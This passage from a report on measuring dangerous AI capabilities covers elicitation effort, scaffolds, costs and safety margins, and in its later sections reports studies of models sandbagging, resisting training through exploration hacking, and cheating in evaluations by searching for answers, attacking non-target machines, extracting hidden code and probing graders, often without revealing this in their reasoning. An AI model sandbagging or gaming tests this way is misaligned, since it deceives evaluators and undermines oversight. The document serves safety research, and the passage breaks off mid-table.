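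A curve of performance against tokens covers only part of elicitation effort, because it doesn't show how the model would perform with a better scaffold, a jailbreak or fine-tuning. The choice of scaffold can also change the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a comparison in which the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Evaluators could draw a separate curve for each major kind of elicitation, such as one for the model as released and another for a fine-tuned version without refusals.

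### What evaluators should report

Readers of published evaluations often cannot tell how much effort went into them. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed about 60 model reports, leaderboards and papers that used their benchmarks. Of these, 69% did not state a token budget, 56% did not state the number of independent runs per task, and 46% did not state how many answers a model could submit per run. Also, 93% did not state a cost limit, though some of these evaluations may not have had one.

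Their recommendations and AISI's would give readers most of what they need to interpret a score:

- Results cover a wide range of budgets, and any comparison between models uses the same budgets and the same set-up.
- If a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the report labels the final score as a lower bound.
- The report gives the limits on tokens, turns, time and money.
- It also gives the number of runs and submissions, and explains what feedback the model received and how the tester divided the tokens between runs.
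- The evaluator justifies these choices by reference to the actor that the test is meant to represent.

The last item matters because a tester can make almost any set-up look reasonable in isolation. For example, telling the model which answers are right is fair only if the attacker would have that feedback too.

A report that measures effort in tokens also needs to give the price, because attackers pay in money. METR argues that the cost should ideally include everything the agent uses, such as the experiments it runs, not just the model's tokens.

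### When testers can stop

Testing models at high budgets is expensive mainly because it takes many runs. At AISI's average of $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 cyber tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models, but they can be a serious obstacle for an academic group or a small independent evaluator.

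Testers can save money by making fewer repeat runs where the result is already clear. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool called optstop that does this. After each batch of results, it calculates a credible interval, the range in which the true success rate probably lies. It stops testing once the interval is narrower than a chosen width W:

upper end − lower end < W

In Pilditch's experiments, W was 5 percentage points, with a 97% probability that the interval contained the true rate. The tool can also stop when further runs barely narrow the interval. It applies these rules to repeated runs of a single task and to whole groups of tasks.

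Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten runs per task. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests that evaluators first apply the tool to tests they have already finished, so they can compare the shortened result with the full one.

The savings may be smaller when success is rare, which is when they would be most useful for applying a threshold. A dangerous ability may appear only once in hundreds of attempts, and a tool that stops after a few dozen failures could miss it. Optstop therefore requires an interval five times narrower when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Even the weakest model in the nine settings succeeded about 5% of the time, so this safeguard was never used there, but Pilditch tested it separately.

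Optstop also reduces only the number of runs, not their length. Testers could use it to establish precisely that a model succeeds 3% of the time with 2 million tokens and still not know whether it would succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. To find out, they need a rule for when to stop raising the budget. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough that the set of tasks a model can complete has stopped growing. It also hopes to predict results at high budgets from runs at lower budgets.

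Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This tends to be high for very small budgets, because few attempts succeed, and high again for very large ones, because testers keep paying for runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that the budget with the lowest cost per success, between these extremes, can be a good one for a test. It is a sensible estimate of how an attacker would want to spend money. But a model may solve more tasks with a larger budget, so stopping there could miss the limit of what the model can do.

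### A worked example

A developer tests a hypothetical model on a proxy task for a serious cyberattack. The developer has set the threshold at a 20% chance of success. Tokens cost $1 per million, and each attempt uses its whole budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Chance of success per attempt | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 | 5% | $20 |
| 10 million | $10 | 15% | $67 |
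| 100 million | $100 | 25% | $400 |

Success rises by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens, so the chance of success with T million tokens is

P = 5% + 10% × log₁₀(T)

This reaches 20% when log₁₀(T) is 1.5, which is about 32 million tokens, or $32. A single $10 attempt has a 15% chance of success, which is below the threshold. If the price of tokens falls by 90%, $10 buys 100 million tokens and the chance rises to 25%. The model is then over the threshold for someone with $10, although neither its weights nor its curve has changed.

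Repeated attempts change the result even more. Ten independent $10 attempts have about an 80% chance of at least one success, compared with 25% for a single $100 attempt. Five $1 attempts are enough to pass 20%. A developer that reported only the $32 crossing point would badly overstate the cost to an attacker who can retry.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and loses nothing by failing. Suppose instead that each failure carries a 20% chance that the target notices and shuts the attacker out. Ten $10 attempts would then have about a 46% chance of producing a success between them.

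The attempts also might not be independent. If the model always succeeds against 15% of targets and never against the rest, retrying the same target is pointless, and the single $100 attempt is the better choice.

The three positions treat the same measurements differently:

| Position | Relevant result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum standard | At least 25%, since the curve is still rising at 100 million tokens | Over the threshold |
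| Realistic-effort standard, one $10 attempt | 15% now, 25% after the price fall | Under now, over later |
| Realistic-effort standard, ten $10 attempts with free retries | About 80% | Over |
| Effort curve | One attempt crosses at $32, and repeated cheap attempts cross at $5 | None until someone chooses the actor and budget |

The size of a safety margin can decide a close case. A developer might have a single $10 attempt in mind but test with a larger budget to be careful. The chance of success is 19.8% at three times the budget, just under the threshold, and 21% at four times, just over it. The developer needs to choose the margin before seeing the curve, because afterwards it could pick whichever multiple gave the answer it wanted.

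The measurements are also uncertain. If the 15% comes from 15 successes in 100 attempts, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%, so the true rate could already be above the 20% threshold. Bringing the top of the interval just below 20% would take about 250 attempts with the same success rate, which would cost $2,500.

"A 20% chance of success" is therefore an incomplete threshold. A usable version might specify an attacker who has no security training, can make ten attempts, and can tell whether each one worked. The attacker would have $100 to spend at the token prices the developer expects a year after release. The model would be over the threshold if this attacker had at least a 20% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could allow for measurement error by comparing the top of the confidence interval, instead of the measured rate, with the 20% threshold.

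### Turning a curve into a decision

An obvious objection is that a curve doesn't settle whether a developer should build stronger safeguards. In the example, the same curve supports either choice. A company under commercial pressure could publish the whole curve, draw attention to the $10 result and release the model. A single score at an agreed budget would at least leave less room for argument.

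Defenders of the curve can reply that the developer should fix the actor, budget, number of attempts and margin before the test. The curve then shows whether the model is over the threshold and how close the decision was. It can also be used for several thresholds, such as one for amateurs and one for criminal groups. A regulator can read a new result from the existing curve if prices fall or it revises its estimate of what attackers can spend, as long as the new budget is within the tested range. With only the $10 score, the regulator would have to ask for another test.

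Someone still has to estimate what each actor can spend. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) offers a starting point for models with public weights. It groups attackers into financial tiers based on what such actors have spent on past operations, then checks the tiers against the cost of AI compute, conventional hacking tools and laboratory equipment. It treats financial capacity as a separate part of an attacker's profile partly because AISI found that larger token budgets bring more success. However, past spending may understate what attackers would spend if a new model made attacks much more profitable.

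The curve adds little information when performance levels off at a low budget. For curves that keep rising, METR lists several ways to reduce the curve to one number, including the gain from each tenfold increase in spending and the score after subtracting the value of the money spent, but each requires someone to decide what matters.

The reply works, but it makes the effort curve more a way of presenting evidence than a third standard. A developer that publishes a curve still needs the maximum standard or the realistic-effort standard to choose which point on it decides whether the model has the capability. If the developer chooses the maximum, it also has to decide how far to extend the curve, and on The Last Ones three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

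## How much ability turns up after the evaluation

Anyone who picks a point on an effort curve before release assumes that people won't get much more out of the model later for the same effort. If they routinely do, a budget fixed at release is too low. Besides raising the token budget, people can get more from a finished model by building better software around it, waiting for computing to get cheaper, or having other AI systems do the elicitation work.

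### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common unit for gains on very different benchmarks and chose training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a better score once it has a web browser, and a model without a browser would need compute C′ to match that score. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

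The estimates come from published results, not new experiments. In these results a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, which often gives only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the enhancement was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

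| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | 80 |
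| InstructGPT, trained on human feedback | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the gains Davidson and colleagues found were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. For GPT-4, that would cost under $500,000, excluding labour, if its training compute cost $50 million, the estimate they use. Many enhancements are therefore affordable for people who could never train such a model.

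The AI Security Institute has repeated the range of a five- to twentyfold gain. But each figure describes the effect of adding one technique to a model that lacked it, often on a narrow kind of task. A tester who already gives the model tools and room to reason sees much of that gain during the evaluation.

METR (2024) measured the gains directly, on 195 fairly easy agent tasks with up to 500,000 tokens each. With the same simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI had trained further by June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent raised success by about as much. METR then added tools, better prompts and a reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised success by another 8 percentage points, but the increase was not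 statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once someone has competently trained it to act as an agent. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement.

Google DeepMind's researchers cite the 20-fold gain on CyberSecEval 2 as evidence of a wide elicitation gap. That gain comes from Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero. The original test gave a model a program's source code and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw, without letting it write out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, with a code browser, a debugger and automatic checking of answers. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the buffer overflow tasks, where 1.00 is a full pass.

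| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 20-fold figure compares 1.00 with the 0.05 in the original CyberSecEval 2 paper, so it combines better tools with more attempts. With 20 attempts on both sides, the gain is fivefold. With one attempt on both sides, it is about 35-fold, largely because the starting score is close to zero. Glazunov and Brand found and removed an unintended shortcut in a second group of tasks. After that, 20 attempts with Naptime scored 0.55, compared with 0.32 for 20 attempts with the original prompt and the same crash detector. The tools clearly helped, but the size of the multiple reflects how restrictive the first test was more than how much ability people discover after a careful one.

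### What a different scaffold adds now

Many researchers now call the scaffold a harness, and they disagree about how much it matters. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that, in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. In some cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which draws on the same leaderboard, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software repair tasks with a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% with the leaderboard's general one.

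Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same scaffold as a control, which most scaffold comparisons don't do. They tested seven models on software repairs in three widely used scaffolds: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating the run with the same scaffold. On a larger set of about 450 tasks, the data ruled out differences between scaffolds of more than 5 percentage points in eight of twelve comparisons.

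They also found exceptions. With one model, OpenCode failed to continue answers that had hit a length limit, and it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. With another model, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. A tester who tries only one scaffold could happen to pick one that works poorly with the model being tested.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) likewise found little benefit from switching scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex had time horizons that were not significantly different from those measured with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Code and Codex might have been expected to do better, because Anthropic and OpenAI built them for their own models. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result. The test may underrate both products somewhat, because they are designed for a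 user who checks in on the work.

These findings are easier to reconcile if a poor scaffold can hide an ability while good scaffolds mostly bring out the same amount of it. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected. Their own study compared three mature products on software repair, the kind of work developers have done the most to train models and build tools for.

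Evaluations in other fields may miss more ability. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests how well models analyze data on where molecules sit in tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% with a slightly modified basic scaffold, 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with the Latch scaffold. A developer that tested biology skills only with a good coding scaffold could have missed almost 14 points.

It isn't clear that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds. On one measure of success, stronger models' results varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73), but there was almost no relation when only full credit counted as success (+0.16).

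### From 62.7% to 99.9% on the same day

A striking recent case is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports results from two scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

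| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

With the adapter, the model got better results at a lower cost at every reasoning setting, so the improvement did not come from applying more effort to the same setup. No amount of extra reasoning in the Standard harness came close to matching it.

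An earlier OpenAI experiment helps to explain why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long, so the model had to work out each game again and again. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the outcome, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way.

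OpenAI already used both settings in its products and offered them to paying customers, so neither case shows outsiders discovering a new technique after a thorough evaluation. A generic scaffold is reasonable for comparing companies' models, as ARC Prize designed it to do. But a developer that used one to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability would be ignoring effort that any customer could make in an afternoon.

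Outsiders sometimes improve a released model's performance a great deal. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, and gives the model's listed score as 30.16%. The Strands run used an open-source scaffold with basic tools for searching files and running code. The two scores are probably not comparable, because the run covered 25 games, the same number that ARC Prize has made public, while ARC Prize keeps a separate set for its main results. The 99.95% score is also a vendor's claim about its own product. Even so, the scaffold is public, so others can now copy the method without having to work it out themselves.

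### What published results leave out

People who estimate what a realistic attacker could do often start from published research, much of which describes weaker models under unknown conditions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to classify 18,574 papers that test AI in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

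The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. But most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in the comparison that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The direction of the gap is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the assumed test date.

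Their findings on disclosure bear more directly on elicitation effort. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts made clear whether it was on. Only 1.18% of the full texts they could assess reported every setting that applied to the model. Yet they estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader who learns that AI failed at a laboratory task may be unable to tell whether the model had tools or could reason before answering.

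The audit did not repeat any of the tests, so it cannot show how many of the failures would disappear with better elicitation. It also covers applied academic research rather than developers' dangerous-capability evaluations, which may use newer models and more effort.

Failing to report the scaffold can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

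### Falling prices

An attacker with a fixed sum of money moves along the effort curve as computing gets cheaper. If the dangerous result costs C today, the attacker can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the attacker can afford it after

t = log(C/B) / log(r) years

Suppose the result costs $1 million and the attacker has $10,000. The attacker can afford it after two years if the cost falls tenfold each year, after about 4.2 years if it falls threefold each year, and after more than 11 years if it falls by a third each year.

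Estimates of r conflict because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, which supports planning for attackers who can afford much more inference within a year or two. But this estimate includes savings from switching to newer, more efficient models, so the price of running one particular model may fall more slowly.

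The cost of a completed task also depends on how many tokens the task takes:

cost per attempt = price per token × tokens used

If the price per token halves but agents use twice as many tokens, the attacker saves nothing. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold nearly doubled its token use without significantly improving the score. They also found that, with the same model, tasks and price list, the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest in one case and under 10% more in others. Toby Ord suggests that the cost of peak performance may have grown exponentially. This is compatible with the cost of a given task falling tenfold a year, because the best models take on longer tasks each year while last year's tasks get cheaper.

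A threshold should take into account how the cost of completing the same dangerous task, including failed attempts, changes over time. A developer could measure this by repeating its proxy tasks each year with the cheapest set-up available at the time. Falling token prices are only a rough substitute.

### When agents do the elicitation

Hours of skilled work are the easiest way to compare the effort of red teams and attackers, but AI agents can now do some of that work. In the Strands runs, the model wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it let Astra run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. A human tester might once have spent days building such tools for the model.

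Models can also generate training data. One method that Davidson and colleagues reviewed in 2023 had a model write programming puzzles and solutions, checked the solutions automatically, and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. It used about 0.04% as much compute as the original training.

Human hours are therefore becoming a poor unit for elicitation effort. Suppose a developer assumes that an attacker can put in 100 hours of skilled work, and that a model needs 1,000 hours of elicitation to become dangerous. The model looks safe by a factor of ten. But if agents can do 900 of those hours for $20 an hour, the attacker needs only $18,000 and the remaining 100 hours. Measuring effort in money, including both labour and computing, would reveal the problem.

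It is uncertain how far this has gone. The games give immediate feedback, as hacking often does, so an agent can tell whether its new tool works. An agent trying to improve a model's advice on growing a virus would get no such feedback without a laboratory. The ARC-AGI-3 agents were also building tools for their own tasks, which is easier than finding a jailbreak or designing a fine-tuning run for another model. Developers can use agents too, including unreleased ones that don't refuse requests, so automation may help red teams before it helps attackers.

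### Margins, forecasts and re-testing

A safety margin, which Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer, can also allow for later gains. METR points out that these gains could come from the developer's own work before the next evaluation or from outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights.

How large the margin has to be depends on how long it must last. If better elicitation is worth a factor of g in training compute each year, and the developer will next be able to act after t years, the margin has to cover a factor of

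g^t

Suppose g is 5. This rate is invented, since the gains that Davidson and colleagues collected are for single techniques rather than a year of progress. A developer that re-tests and can add safeguards within three months needs a margin of about 1.5 times the training compute, and one that takes a year needs 5 times. For a model that people will use for three years after its weights become public, the margin is 125 times.

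A forecast can replace the invented rate, but the forecasting methods are still new. Eli and Joel warned in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* that their early attempt contained a lot of guesswork. Davidson and colleagues thought it was unclear how much several techniques would improve a model when combined, or how the gains change as models grow. METR extrapolated aggressively when it projected the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's successors six months ahead, but it could not rule out that something like an algorithmic breakthrough would break the trend.

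Re-testing depends less on accurate forecasts. A developer can repeat its evaluation every few months, and also whenever a much better scaffold appears or prices drop sharply. Re-testing would have caught the jump on ARC-AGI-3 even if no forecaster had expected it. It makes a smaller margin acceptable, but the developer still needs one because attackers can use a new method before the next test.

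Re-testing helps much less once the weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw the model after a bad result. Warning other people may still help, since software companies could fix the flaws that the model can now exploit, and the developer could use a wider margin for its next release. But it can't widen the margin for the model it has already released.

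## When a score misstates ability: sandbagging and cheating

Re-testing a model only helps if the new score reflects what the model can do with the effort that testers put in. The score is too low if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in the test. It is too high if the model gets credit for a task through a shortcut that the task was not supposed to allow, which evaluators call cheating.

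### When nobody has to elicit the ability

Matching a human attacker's elicitation effort makes little sense if the model might produce a harmful result unprompted. For example, a company might let a model write much of its code and worry that the model will insert backdoors, hidden flaws that let an intruder in later. A model that writes clumsy backdoors in the test could still write good ones at work, without any attacker's effort to elicit that ability.

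Generalization-bounding elicitation tries to set an upper limit on what a model might do in deployment that it did not do in testing. Testers prompt or train a version of the model to do its best, then use it as a proxy for the deployed model, much as human-bounding elicitation uses a red team as a proxy for an attacker. If this version is at least as capable as the original could be in deployment, its failure at a task is evidence that the original would fail too.

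Sandbagging can also undermine tests for misuse. If a model underperforms only when it recognises a test, an attacker who asks it for help may get more from it than a red team that worked for months. Giving the red team as many hours as an attacker would spend would not fix this, so the realistic-effort standard needs some protection against sandbagging even when human attackers are the only concern.

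### Arguing from a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model, which has no training to refuse, is convenient because a developer can use the same version for every dangerous-capability test. To argue that prompting it brings out everything the original could do, the developer needs three claims:

- The developer has listed the plausible reasons for underperformance. Besides sandbagging, these include a lingering reluctance to do harm and a habit of imitating people on tasks where another method would work better.
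- Helpful-only training removes most of them.
- The ones that it doesn't remove are unlikely to be present.

The second claim is plausible if the model is reluctant to do harmful tasks in general, because the developer can include some of those tasks in the training. But the model might sandbag only on the few tests that matter most, and helpful-only training may never include those. The argument then depends on the third claim.

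A developer could support the third claim by showing that the model cannot come up with a sandbagging strategy, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and that it doesn't fail easy tasks while passing hard ones. Following the trend is weak evidence when an ability improves irregularly, and nobody knows what a normal pattern of scores looks like for an unusual skill. It is also getting harder to argue that models cannot come up with a sandbagging strategy. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation.

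METR nevertheless found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. METR thought that if OpenAI could catch and report cheating and attempts to hide misconduct, it would probably also notice more worrying tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

### Arguing from fine-tuning on the task

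The developer can instead fine-tune the model on some examples of the dangerous task and measure it on others. The two main assumptions are that a model that would underperform on the test examples would also underperform on the training examples, and that the training would then remove the underperformance.

The first assumption can fail when there are few tasks. If a developer randomly divides ten tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model underperforms on only one, there is a 50% chance that the training set doesn't include that task. Developers may also make the two sets different on purpose, to avoid teaching the skill they want to measure. This makes a model more likely to underperform only on the test set.

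The second assumption holds only if training rewards the model's best work. Training on human demonstrations does this only when people can do the task about as well as the model could. This may not be a problem yet for most tasks, because a person can spend a week preparing an example of something a model does in five minutes. It becomes a problem when no person would think of the model's best method.

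Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but a model can undermine it by deliberately avoiding the answers that would earn a reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this and found that they could resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, though fine-tuning on benign examples quickly recovered their ability.

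### Recovering ability that researchers had hidden

Researchers can check these assumptions by hiding an ability of known strength in a model and then trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

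On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others as well, even when each subject had its own password.

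The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often performed far worse than they did with the password, no matter how many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

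Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model rarely solved a problem and so there was little to reward. In a small experiment with simple functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. A naturally hidden ability might therefore be harder to recover than one that researchers hid after training.

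*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models and found that fine-tuning generally worked best. It also tested "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts the internal activations the task depends on. Steering, which adds to a model's activations, failed to elicit the hidden capability.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got a different result by replacing part of the activation instead of adding to it. They compared honest and underperforming runs to find a direction v, of length 1, along which the activations differed. They then changed each activation h to

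h − (h·v)v + t·v

where t is the average value along v in the honest runs. The subtraction removes the current value in that direction, and the last term puts in the honest one.

Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of runs were enough to find the direction. A direction found using school science questions also recovered hidden answers to questions about hazardous subjects.

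Their explanation for the earlier failure matters for effort curves. In one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value along v was −28 when the model underperformed and +68 when it was honest. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero moved it 29% of the way and recovered only 26% of the hidden performance. A tester who increased the intervention gradually could have seen a flat curve and stopped just before accuracy rose.

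The method recovered only 44% of the hidden performance in a locked version of Gemma-2-9B from *The Elicitation Game*, and it did not restore coherent answers in a circuit-broken model. In the password experiments, the researchers used the password to get the honest runs, so an evaluator without it would need another way to get a few honest answers.

### Recovering an ability is easier than detecting sandbagging

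Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could tell which models were sandbagging. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which had hidden abilities. A blue team of three or four people examined them for 160 person-hours without training them, then for 80 more with training allowed. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

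| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid only its hacking ability | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

A verdict counted as correct if the team gave a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a benign model at most 50%. The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. It probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet these thresholds, but its errors were still large. At the end of the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

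The blue team had mostly searched for prompts that raised a model's score by a suspicious amount, but benign models often improved just as much. Fine-tuning on a single solved example worked far better and fully recovered the hidden ability of both sandbagging models. The result for Oak came from work after the game, because the team had run out of time to train models on the hacking tasks.

Two other kinds of training show where the developer's arguments can fail. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't raise their scores, which is a problem for anyone relying on a helpful-only model. Earlier studies had more success when the training data was closer to the test. Training on a different task helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not with Oak, which underperformed on one kind of task.

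The blue team's 160 hours of reading, prompting and measuring activations revealed less about Cedar than one demonstration did, so counting hours would have given a misleading picture of the effort. A developer concerned about sandbagging should probably specify which kinds of elicitation testers must use, as well as how long they spend.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding random noise to a model's weights to reveal hidden ability without needing demonstrations. But when Taylor and colleagues took the best score at any noise level, it was only about 9% above the original score on tasks where the model was sandbagging, compared with 4% on tasks where it wasn't. Le and colleagues found that the method failed on all eleven of their password-locked models.

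### Models that might behave differently after training

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that reasons about when to underperform. Such a model could do well during training and underperform again afterwards.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* describes a test of this problem with supervisors weaker than the model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, the researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. They then tried to recover its ability using GPT-4o-mini or the even weaker Llama 3.1-8B as supervisor. Combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning reliably recovered it on mathematics, science and coding tasks.

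The summary published by MATS, a research programme that supported the work, adds the important condition that the model must not be able to tell training from deployment. Otherwise it can perform well in training and go back to sandbagging in deployment. I think this is a bigger problem for a company that wants good work from the model than for an evaluator applying a threshold, because a model that performs a dangerous task well during training has already shown the evaluator that ability. The evaluator still has a problem if the model underperforms on dangerous tasks that were not part of the training.

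### How often models cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. The term does not imply intent to deceive. In AISI's cyber tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%, GPT-5.5 at 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks the differences depend substantially on how developers trained the models.

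These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's successes were false. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in the results it has published. But the automated monitor that produced the rates can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher.

Asking a model about its cheating is a poor check. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40%.

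### An estimate between 11 and 270 hours

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can affect a score. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work.

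METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
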